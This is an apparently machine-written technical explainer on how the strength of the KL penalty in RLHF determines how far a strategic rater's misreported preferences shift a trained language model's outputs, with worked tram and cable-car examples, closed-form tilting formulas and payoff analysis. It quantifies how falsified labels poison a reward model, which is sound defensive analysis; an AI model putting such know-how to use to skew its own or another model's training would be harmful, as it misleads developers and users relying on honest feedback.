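# How the strength of KL regularization sets the payoff from manipulating a reward model

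## Reward models, KL penalties and strategic raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The weight on that penalty, the KL coefficient β, controls how strongly a change in the scores affects what the model writes, and therefore how much a rater can gain by lying about their preferences.

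Suppose people ask a model whether their city should build a tram line or buy more buses. Before preference training, it recommends the tram in 20% of its answers and buses in the other 80%. Truthful ratings would give both recommendations the same reward, but one rater who wants more trams misreports some comparisons, which raises the reward for tram answers by half a point. How much more often the trained model recommends the tram also depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The tram's share hardly changes if β is large, but it can rise to almost every answer if β is small.

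### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. This supervised step produces the reference policy, π_ref. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, and a language model is one such rule.

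The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. OpenAI fitted the reward model to these comparisons, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO) drew responses from the language model, scored them with the reward model and made high-scoring responses more likely.

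The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows, where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The odds are this probability divided by its complement, and their logarithm is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The difference in reward between two responses is therefore the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of half a point gives the higher-reward response odds of about 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance, and a gap of two points gives it an 88% chance.

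Ouyang's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same reward gap, and the Bradley–Terry model accounted for all the disagreement, that rate would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.6 points. An exaggeration of half a point is therefore modest and well within the range over which honest raters differ.

Training fits the reward model by choosing parameters that maximize the probability of the recorded choices. It minimizes the sum over all comparisons of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. Each comparison's term has the same form whether its label is true or false.

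The formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims for. A rater who raised the rewards of both tram and bus answers by half a point would therefore achieve nothing, while lowering bus answers by half a point would have the same effect as raising tram answers by that amount.

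The unit of reward can change after the reward model is fitted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the best of four texts, then rescaled the rewards to a variance of one over the starting model's outputs. After that rescaling, half a point of reward means half a standard deviation and can no longer be read directly as log-odds.

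### The penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and the reference policy it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. In the tram example the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose training moves them to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8), which with natural logarithms comes to 0.277 − 0.173, or about 0.105. It is zero when the two policies agree. It is not symmetric: exchanging the roles of the two policies gives 0.092.

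Policy optimization then looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over the prompts. Rafailov and colleagues state the objective in this form, and so does a current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It reaches beyond human ratings: *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training on automatically checkable answers uses the same expression with a different source of reward. The same work cautions that practical algorithms optimize approximations to the objective.

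Typical implementations apply the penalty at each token (a word or part of one). They subtract β times the token's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The reward model's score is usually added once, at the end of the response. The token penalties for a whole response sum to β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), and the average of this sum over the trained model's own responses is β times the KL divergence.

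Here is the objective for four candidate policies in the tram example, with a reward of 0.5 for tram answers and 0 for bus answers.

| Share of tram answers | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 1.146 | −0.696 | 0.335 |

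At β = 1, the best of the four policies recommends the tram 30% of the time, and going to 40% is worse than not moving at all. At β = 0.1, the best policy recommends it 90% of the time. The exact optimum, which has a closed formula, need not fall on any of these rows, but they show roughly how far the same half point moves it: about ten percentage points at β = 1 and at least seventy at β = 0.1.

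Researchers introduced the penalty to deal with an unreliable reward model. Ziegler and colleagues expected a model trained only to maximize a positive-sentiment score to produce incoherent text. They relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic because their raters judged only style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the penalty because it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the penalty as a trust region, a neighbourhood of the reference policy that the trained policy is penalized for leaving, and warns that without the penalty, training can settle on a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

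None of these reasons concerns dishonest raters. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so it limits the influence of truthful and manipulative raters in the same way.

### Strategic raters

A strategic rater misreports their preferences to move the trained model towards their true ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. Each rater has a true reward function and values a policy by the expected true reward of its outputs. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true function, while a strategic rater's follow those for an invented one. A rater whose true reward is one point higher for the tram than for buses would choose the tram answer in 73% of comparisons. To pretend that the gap is three points, they would choose it in 95%. No single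 label can show that this rater is misreporting, because an honest rater could have given the same one.

Exaggeration is the usual form of misreporting in this literature. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as the departments of a company, that jointly pay for one fine-tuned model and can each submit a more polarized version of their preferences. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates on a scale from 0 to 10 and always gives a 0 or a 10 to pull the average as far as possible. But Hao and Duan's raters want weight in the aggregation of feedback for its own sake. The raters relevant to the payoff from manipulation are those who care about what the finished model writes, as in the other two works.

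How easily such a person could take part depends on who does the rating. OpenAI screened its contractors for InstructGPT and stayed in close contact with them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies feedback from ordinary anonymous users, for whom contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible. A rater also needs some idea of how the developer combines the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand that rule.

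Let r be the reward model fitted to truthful ratings and r′ the one fitted after the misreporting. The reward shift is δ(x, y) = r′(x, y) − r(x, y). Its range R is the largest value of δ over all responses minus the smallest. In the tram example, δ is 0.5 for tram answers and 0 for bus answers, so R = 0.5. The honest policy π maximizes the objective for r, and the manipulated policy π′ maximizes it for r′, with the same β and reference policy. The manipulator's gain is the strategic rater's expected utility under π′ minus their expected utility under π.

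The analysis takes δ as given. It leaves aside which comparisons a rater must falsify to produce δ, how much of the data they must supply and how several strategic raters interact. In the standard pipeline, these problems can naturally be separated from the effect of β, because the developer fits the reward model before β is used. They are harder to separate when raters keep working during optimization. Ziegler and colleagues also tried this, sampling new answers from the partly trained model and refitting the reward model as they went. In that setup, β influences which answers the raters see.

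Honest raters disagree and lose concentration, but if their errors scatter around a stable preference, more labels reduce the effect. Misreporting for advantage differs from this noise because it biases labels in one direction, which averaging does not remove. Such a bias can also be unintentional. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest as a hypothesis to test that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements the same way.

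Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their problem from research on adversarial corruption, which studies how badly the result can suffer when someone alters a fraction of the data. Unlike a saboteur, who may be content with any damage, a strategic rater wants a model that is better by their own standards, so they have no reason to promote gibberish.

δ has the same effect on the trained model's output probabilities whether it comes from a tired rater, a saboteur or a rater who likes trams. The motive matters for the gain, which is undefined until someone's utility is specified.

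### Which way β runs

Throughout, β multiplies the KL penalty, so a large β means strong regularization and keeps the model near the reference policy. Papers use different symbols and sometimes differ on whether a larger value means stronger regularization. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses η for the same quantity. Sun and colleagues use λ and weigh the penalty it multiplies against the sum of the groups' rewards, so adding groups weakens the regularization unless λ also grows.

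The symbol γ is easy to misread because papers define it differently. In *REBEL* (2024), which compares several training algorithms on a summarization task, γ is the KL coefficient itself and is set to 0.05. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) multiplies the penalty by 1/γ, so a larger γ means weaker regularization, and a γ of 20 corresponds to a β of 0.05.

The β in a configuration file can also be a misleading measure of how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Halving all rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. The effective coefficient is the β that governs the policy after accounting for these factors.

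In best-of-n selection, the other common way of using a reward model, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This method has no β, so n plays that role instead. A larger n gives the reward model, and any shift in it, more influence over the output.

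## How a reward shift changes output probabilities

Comparing four candidate policies in the tram example narrowed the search to a range that contains the best one. An exact formula gives the best policy for any rewards and any β. Putting the shifted rewards into it shows how much the probability of each response changes.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. Let q be any candidate policy. The objective is

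J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / π_ref(y)].

The reward r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Call their sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and divide by it:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing the denominator as Z × π(y) turns the objective into

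J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π).

Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on q. The choice of q therefore affects only the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise. So π is the only optimum, and its objective value is β log Z.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the formula this way in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Tomihari and Sato (2026) use the same rewriting in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* for a model whose reward is its own log-probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead derives the formula with calculus, setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero and using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one.

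In the tram example, with a reward of 0.5 for tram answers and β = 1, Z is 0.2 × 1.649 + 0.8 = 1.130, and the tram's share is 0.330/1.130, or 29.2%. At β = 0.1, the exponential is e⁵, about 148, and the share is 97.4%. The best candidate considered earlier had a share of 90%, yet its objective was only slightly lower (0.335 against 0.342). Near the optimum, a sizeable change in the tram's share can barely change the objective.

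The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global maximum. Xiao and colleagues state these as working hypotheses, and both assumptions hold only approximately in actual training.

A constant added to every reward cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. Developers often subtract an average reward to stabilize training. This also cancels, so it is harmless but gives no protection against a reward shift. The rewards and β affect the output probabilities only through the ratio r/β.

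### Tilting the honest policy

If r comes from truthful ratings, π is the honest policy. Replacing r with r + δ gives the manipulated policy:

π′(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(δ(y)/β) / Z′.

The first two factors equal Z × π(y). The new sum Z′ is Σ Z π(y) exp(δ(y)/β), which is Z times the average of exp(δ/β) under the honest policy. Z cancels, leaving

π′(y) = π(y) exp(δ(y)/β) / E_π[exp(δ/β)],

where E_π denotes an average over responses drawn from π. The manipulated policy is the honest policy multiplied by the exponential of the shift over β, then rescaled.

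This operation is called exponential tilting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the term for RLHF itself, which tilts the reference policy towards outputs that raters find acceptable. Misreporting adds a second tilt. The reference policy and the honest rewards affect the result only through the honest policy they produce. Two developers with different starting models and different rewards, but the same honest policy and the same β, would get the same effect from the same shift.

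Dividing the formula for one response a by the formula for another response b removes the average:

π′(a)/π′(b) = [π(a)/π(b)] × exp((δ(a) − δ(b))/β).

At a given β, the change in two responses' relative probability depends only on the difference between their reward shifts, so a response can lose probability even though misreporting raised its reward. Suppose the honest policy recommends trams, buses and cycle lanes a third of the time each, and misreporting adds 0.5 to the reward for trams and 0.1 to the reward for cycle lanes. The probability of recommending cycle lanes falls from 33% to 29% at β = 1 and to 1.8% at β = 0.1. A response gains probability only if its shift exceeds β log E_π[exp(δ/β)], a kind of average that gives extra weight to the largest shifts. In this example the threshold is 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 0.1.

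The manipulated policy is still at least as likely as the honest one to produce a response whose shift exceeds any given level. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves, for a reward model without errors, that tilting raises the probability of exceeding any given level of quality, and the same argument applies to a tilt by δ.

A tilt can also counteract a reward shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looks for the policy closest to an already optimized one that keeps the average of some quantity A no higher than in the base model. If the optimized policy breaks that limit, the solution multiplies its probabilities by exp(−ηA), with η just large enough to meet the limit, and divides by the average of exp(−ηA) under the optimized policy. In the notation used here, that correction is a reward shift of −βηA. A developer who knew δ could undo a manipulation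 completely by subtracting δ from the reward, but developers normally see only the sum r + δ.

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward shift confined to questions about transport doesn't change the probabilities of answers about cooking. Whether δ stays confined depends on the reward model, which can generalize from false comparisons to prompts that nobody rated, and δ includes any resulting change in reward on those prompts.

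### Raising a single response

Suppose the shift raises one response by δ and leaves the others alone. If the honest policy gives that response probability p, the ratio formula yields

p′/(1 − p′) = exp(δ/β) × p/(1 − p).

The shift multiplies the odds of the response by exp(δ/β), which adds δ/β to its log-odds. The probabilities of all other responses shrink by a common factor, so their ratios to each other stay the same.

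The same rule applies to a group of responses, such as all the texts that recommend a tram, if the reward shift is the same for each. In that case, p is the group's total probability. A language model can word one recommendation in an enormous number of ways, each very improbable, so a strategic rater usually cares about this total.

The main example adds a cable car to the city's options. Before preference training, the model recommends a cable car in 1% of its answers, trams in 19.8% and buses in 79.2%. Honest ratings give all three the same reward, so the honest policy equals the reference policy for any β. A strategic rater then raises the reward for cable-car answers by half a point.

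| β | Odds of the cable car multiplied by | Cable car | Tram | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 1.0% | 19.8% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 78.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 11.0% | 17.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60.0% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.36% |

At β = 1, the rater's ratings add about six cable-car answers per thousand. At β = 0.1, the same ratings make the cable car the model's usual recommendation, and at β = 0.05 it is almost the only one. In every row, the model still recommends buses four times as often as trams.

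Halving β squares the multiplier, so a half-point reward shift gives a multiplier of 12.2 at β = 0.2, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. The cable car's share of answers follows an S-shaped curve in 1/β, with most of the change in a narrow range. It reaches half when δ/β equals log 99, which for the same half-point shift means β ≈ 0.109. A developer might regard moving β from 0.2 to 0.05 as ordinary tuning, but it would raise the cable car's share from one answer in nine to nearly all of them.

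### The shift in terms of win rates

The difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so raising the first response's reward by δ and leaving the second's unchanged multiplies the first's preference odds by exp(δ). The same shift multiplies the trained model's odds of producing the first response rather than the second by exp(δ/β), which is exp(δ) raised to the power 1/β.

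If a manipulation multiplies a response's predicted win rate, expressed as odds, by a factor k, it multiplies the policy's odds of producing that response by k^(1/β).

| Change in predicted win rate | Odds ratio | Policy odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 50% to 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1,760 | 3.1 million |

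One percentage point of win rate at β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten points at β = 1. Increasing the cable car's win rate from 50% to 60% would raise its share of answers from 1% to 1.5% at β = 1, to 37% at β = 0.1 and to 97% at β = 0.05. Each percentage point also has a larger effect near the ends of the scale, where the odds change faster, so a rise from 90% to 95% has a larger effect than one from 50% to 60%.

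These win rates are the fitted reward model's predictions, not the share of labels that someone falsified. If the developer multiplies the fitted rewards by a constant c before optimization, the exponent becomes c/β.

### Honest majorities and preference collapse

The exponent 1/β applies to truthful ratings too. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if a fraction p of raters prefer the first of two responses, the optimal policy gives the first a weight of π_ref × p^(1/β) and the second a weight of π_ref × (1 − p)^(1/β). According to the paper, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p and 1 − p to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the first response and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the model produces the first 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1.

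Smaller majorities also grow. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. With a neutral reference policy and β = 0.1, the formula gives constructions 98% of the attempts, all of which fail if only coordinates work. A majority of 51% becomes 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. With no penalty, the majority option gets all of the probability, as Xiao and colleagues also prove.

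Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They calculate that at β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, any response with more than 70% support ends up with over 99% of the probability. But they mainly blame the reference policy. Even at β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' preferences only if the reference policy gave the responses equal probability.

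Both explanations come from one equation. For two responses,

log-odds under the policy = log-odds under π_ref + (1/β) × log-odds of the raters' preference.

Slocum and colleagues stress the second term, where a small β exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues are concerned with bias from the first term, which can outweigh the majority's preference. For example, if 70% of raters prefer a response that the reference policy chooses only 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 chooses it 37% of the time.

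Xiao and colleagues also measured how lopsided reference policies are. They drew pairs of responses to the same prompt from the openly available models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model usually put nearly all of a pair's probability on one response, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The suspected cause is length, because the probability of a text falls roughly exponentially as the text grows. If so, the imbalance mostly reflects wording and is weak evidence of how often the model recommends one thing over another. This is another reason to apply the odds rule to the total probability of a recommendation rather than to single texts.

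A misreported preference affects only the second term. A reference policy that strongly favors one response changes the manipulated response's starting odds, but β alone determines how much a given reward shift multiplies them. A false difference in reward has the same effect on the odds as a true one of the same size, so the effect of a manipulation depends heavily on how evenly honest opinion is divided.

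Suppose honest raters prefer buses to trams by 52% to 48% and the reference policy is neutral. A policy trained on honest ratings with β = 0.1 recommends buses 69% of the time. If misreporting lowers the predicted preference for buses to 48%, that share falls to 31%. At β = 0.01, the same four-point shift reduces it from 99.97% to 0.03%. Honest raters on the losing side have almost no influence at this β, with or without misreporting, and the shift changes which side loses.

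Manipulation has much less effect against a large honest majority. If raters prefer buses by 80% to 20%, a reward shift of half a point raises the tram's predicted win rate to 29%. At β = 0.1, the shift still multiplies the tram's odds by 148, but weak regularization amplifies the honest preference for buses just as strongly. Honest ratings alone would reduce the tram to about one answer in a million, so the shift raises it only to about one in 7,000.

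### What matching regularization does to a shift

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one whose optimal policy reproduces the raters' preferences. This preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so if raters prefer one response to another 70% to 30%, the two responses' probabilities are in a 70 to 30 ratio. They derive a differential equation that a penalty must satisfy to have this policy as its optimum. The solution is a bonus of −log π(y) for each response, apart from constants that do not affect the optimum. The average of this bonus over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The bonus must have a weight of exactly one, because any other weight would again raise exp(r(y)) to a power other than one.

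Raising a response's reward by δ would then multiply the policy's odds of producing it by exp(δ), whereas under the KL penalty it multiplies them by exp(δ/β). A half-point increase would multiply the odds by 1.65, and moving a win rate from 50% to 60% would multiply them by 1.5. A manipulator would still have influence, but a false preference would change the model's odds by the same factor as it changes the predicted preference odds.

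This formula no longer contains the reference policy, which is a problem because the reference policy made nonsense improbable, and the number of nonsensical token sequences is astronomical. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the pure version, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48, but one of its sample outputs repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times.

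Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and keeps a KL-style penalty with weight one for the rest. Probabilities are again proportional to exp(r(y)) above the threshold, and to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) for the other responses, with the same rescaling. Because the weight is one in both groups, a reward shift of δ multiplies the probability of any affected response by exp(δ) before rescaling. However, with equal rewards, all texts above the threshold become equally likely, so the cable car's honest share would depend on how many of those texts recommend it, no longer on the 1% in the reference model.

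To test the conditional version, Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). The trained models' preferences moved closer to the reward model's but still did not match them.

Those experiments did not always remove the exponent, either. Xiao and colleagues divided the fitted reward by β before applying their method, arguing that a fitted reward model is often inaccurate and that the rescaled reward may approximate true preferences better. The Llama result comes from runs with β = 1, where the division changes nothing. The OPT result comes from β = 0.1, where half a point of shift would multiply the odds by 148, just as under the ordinary penalty. Matching regularization therefore limits the effect of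 a shift only if the reward stays on the scale the reward model learned.

Slocum and colleagues offer a more adjustable remedy, which they call Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty does two jobs at once: it rewards spread-out answers, and it penalizes answers that the reference policy finds improbable. They give the two jobs separate weights, α for the first and β for the second. The optimal policy is then proportional to

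π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary formula. With α = 1, the policy represents the raters' preferences proportionally, apart from any remaining influence of the reference policy. A reward shift of δ now multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(δ/α), instead of the exp(δ/β) in the ordinary formula.

In the cable-car example, keep β at 0.1, treat the three recommendations as three single responses, and raise α.

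| α | Honest share of the cable car | Odds multiplied by | Share after a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 1.0% | 148 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% | 12.2 | 48% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.65 | 36% |

The multiplier falls steeply as α increases, but the honest share rises because a larger α also flattens the reference policy. The manipulation adds 59 percentage points in the first row, 41 in the second and about 11 in the third. Raising β to 0.2 under the ordinary penalty gives the same multiplier of 12.2 but raises the cable car's probability only from 1% to 11%. A larger β is therefore the better protection for developers concerned only about manipulation, while Soft Preference Learning is for those who also want to preserve minority answers.

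Both routes have drawbacks. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another open model, and found that their method gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual technique, which flattens the probabilities token by token. But quality still began to fall at large α, and the best results came from values between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality. They suggest this is partly because much disagreement between raters is random error, which some exaggeration of the majority filters out, as a majority vote would. Where one-sided misreporting is enough to tip the majority, the same exaggeration amplifies the manipulation.

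## What the manipulator gains and what others lose

A reward shift multiplies the odds of the responses it favors by a factor that grows quickly as β falls. A strategic rater's gain from this depends on how much they value the responses that become more likely, compared with those that become less likely. If u(y) is the rater's utility from response y, the gain is E_π′[u] − E_π[u].

### The gain as a covariance

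The manipulated policy is the honest policy multiplied by exp(δ/β) and rescaled, so its average utility is

E_π′[u] = E_π[u exp(δ/β)] / E_π[exp(δ/β)].

Subtracting E_π[u] and putting both terms over the same denominator gives

gain = Cov_π(u, exp(δ/β)) / E_π[exp(δ/β)].

Cov_π, the covariance over responses drawn from the honest policy, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if responses that the rater values more tend to have larger shifts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves the same identity for a model before and after preference training, with the whole reward in place of δ. The identity holds whenever one policy is an exponential tilt of the other.

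If the shift is small compared with β, exp(δ/β) is close to 1 + δ/β, and the gain is approximately

Cov_π(u, δ)/β.

In the cable-car example, if the rater's utility is 1 for cable-car answers and 0 for all others, the gain is the rise in the cable car's share. The approximation becomes p(1 − p)δ/β, where p is the honest share of 1%. For a half-point shift, it gives a rise of 0.50 percentage points at β = 1, where the exact rise is 0.64, and 5 points at β = 0.1, where the exact rise is 59.

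The approximation fails at β = 0.1 because it holds the covariance at its starting value. As the shift grows from zero to its full size, the policy changes, and the rater's utility increases at a rate set by the covariance under the current policy. When the cable car's share climbs from 1% to 50%, p(1 − p) rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, so a small increase in the shift becomes up to 25 times as effective. Slocum and colleagues describe values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 as typical. At those values, half a point is a large shift, and only the exact formula is safe to use.

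Tomihari and Sato derive the same rate of change and illustrate it with an experiment. They sharpened the output distribution of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, towards answers to which the model already assigned high probability. They then gave the answers synthetic rewards whose correlation with the model's log-probability ranged from positive to negative. The gain in synthetic reward grew roughly linearly with the covariance between reward and log-probability. They sharpened the distribution with a sampling procedure rather than by training, so the result supports the covariance formula but does not show that training reaches the tilted policy.

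### Where a shift pays

A shift benefits the manipulator only where the honest policy's answers still vary. If every honest answer recommends buses, the recommendation cannot covary with anything. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes this point about factual questions. If a model is confident of the answer whatever the user suggests, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which the paper says effectively eliminates the amplification. But how close it must be depends on β. A 1% share of honest answers recommending the cable car protected its opponents fairly well at β = 1 but hardly at all at β = 0.1.

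The shift must also line up with what the rater wants. Suppose it raises a single response z by a small amount δ. The gain is then approximately

π(z) × δ × (u(z) − E_π[u]) / β,

so raising z pays only if the rater prefers it to the average honest answer. A response can be better than the worst option and still fail this test. Take a city where the honest policy recommends trams in 79.2% of answers, buses in 19.8% and cable cars in 1%, and a rater who values these at 1, 0 and 0.5. Raising cable-car answers by half a point at β = 0.1 increases their share to 60%, mostly at the expense of trams, and the rater's expected utility falls from 0.80 to 0.62.

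Sun and colleagues derive the same quantity more generally. For a broad class of penalties, they define a function t(z) that indicates whether a group benefits from raising or lowering its reported reward for response z. For the KL penalty, this function simplifies to (u(z) − E_π[u])/β. In their model, each group reports rewards between 0 and 1, and one version fixes the highest value at 1. For that version, they prove that truthful reporting is not optimal if t(z) differs from zero for any response that the group values strictly between 0 and 1. Under the KL penalty, truthful reporting can therefore be optimal only if all such responses are exactly as good for the group as the average output, which would be a coincidence.

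In the simplest case, a group's rewards are not all equal and the lowest is above zero. The group can then gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

Pure exaggeration is also safe for the rater under the formula. A rater who overstates their own utility by a constant factor produces a shift δ = c × u, with c positive, and the small-shift gain is c × Var_π(u)/β. Variance is never negative, so neither is the gain. The same holds at every stage as the shift grows, so exaggeration never hurts the rater, even if they know nothing about the honest policy or β. This result requires the fitted reward model to reproduce the exaggeration evenly over all responses.

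Sun and colleagues tested misreporting with Llama-2-7B. In one of their two tasks, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humor, and the groups' relative sizes were 3 to 7, equal, or 7 to 3. One group overstated the difference between its own reward and the other group's. The more it overstated, the more highly it valued the resulting model. The researchers trained one model per reward, blended the models in various proportions, and chose the blend that scored best on the reported objective, instead of training a new model for each report. The experiment shows that misreporting changes which blend is chosen, but leaves open how far a full training run would have moved the model.

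A rater can benefit from shifting the reward model even if the shift doesn't directly affect anything the rater values. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that no labeler cares about. The covariance formula allows for such indirect effects. For example, if tram answers usually include a map and bus answers usually do not, a rater can promote trams by claiming to prefer answers with maps.

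### When weaker regularization stops helping the manipulator

A smaller β always increases the factor exp(δ/β), but it also strengthens the effect of honest ratings when they favor a different response. Weaker regularization therefore doesn't always amplify manipulation. It does in the cable-car example because honest ratings there gave every option the same reward.

If two responses have equal reference probability and the rater's favorite trails the other by one point of honest reward, the favorite's honest probability is σ(−1/β). A shift of δ raises its probability to σ((δ − 1)/β). The table shows the increase in percentage points for three values of δ.

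| β | Honest probability of the favorite | Rise with δ = 0.5 | Rise with δ = 1 | Rise with δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.8% | 6.0 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 10.9 | 23.1 | 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 15.0 | 38.1 | 61.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 6.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.7 | 50.0 | 99.3 |

With a shift of half a point, the gain rises as β falls, peaks at 15 percentage points at β ≈ 0.47, and then shrinks. At β = 0.1, the favorite would be only about one answer in 22,000 with honest ratings, and the shift raises its share to just 0.7%. With a shift of 1.5 points, the gain keeps growing as β falls, until the favorite has nearly all of the probability.

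As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. With two responses, a shift gains the rater nothing unless it exceeds the honest gap, at which point all the probability moves to the rater's favorite. With more than two, a shift still matters only if it changes which response wins, and the rater's gain is the utility of the winner under r + δ minus the utility of the winner under r. A rater who cannot raise their favorite above the honest winner may still gain by lowering the winner's reward until a third response that they prefer to it wins.

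If the shift exactly cancels the gap, the two responses tie. The optimal policy then divides the probability between them in the same proportions as the reference policy at every β, which is why the middle column of rises levels off at 50 points. If the responses already tie before the shift, as with the cable car, the policy keeps the reference proportions however small β is. Any positive shift, however small, then moves all the probability to the favored response as β approaches zero.

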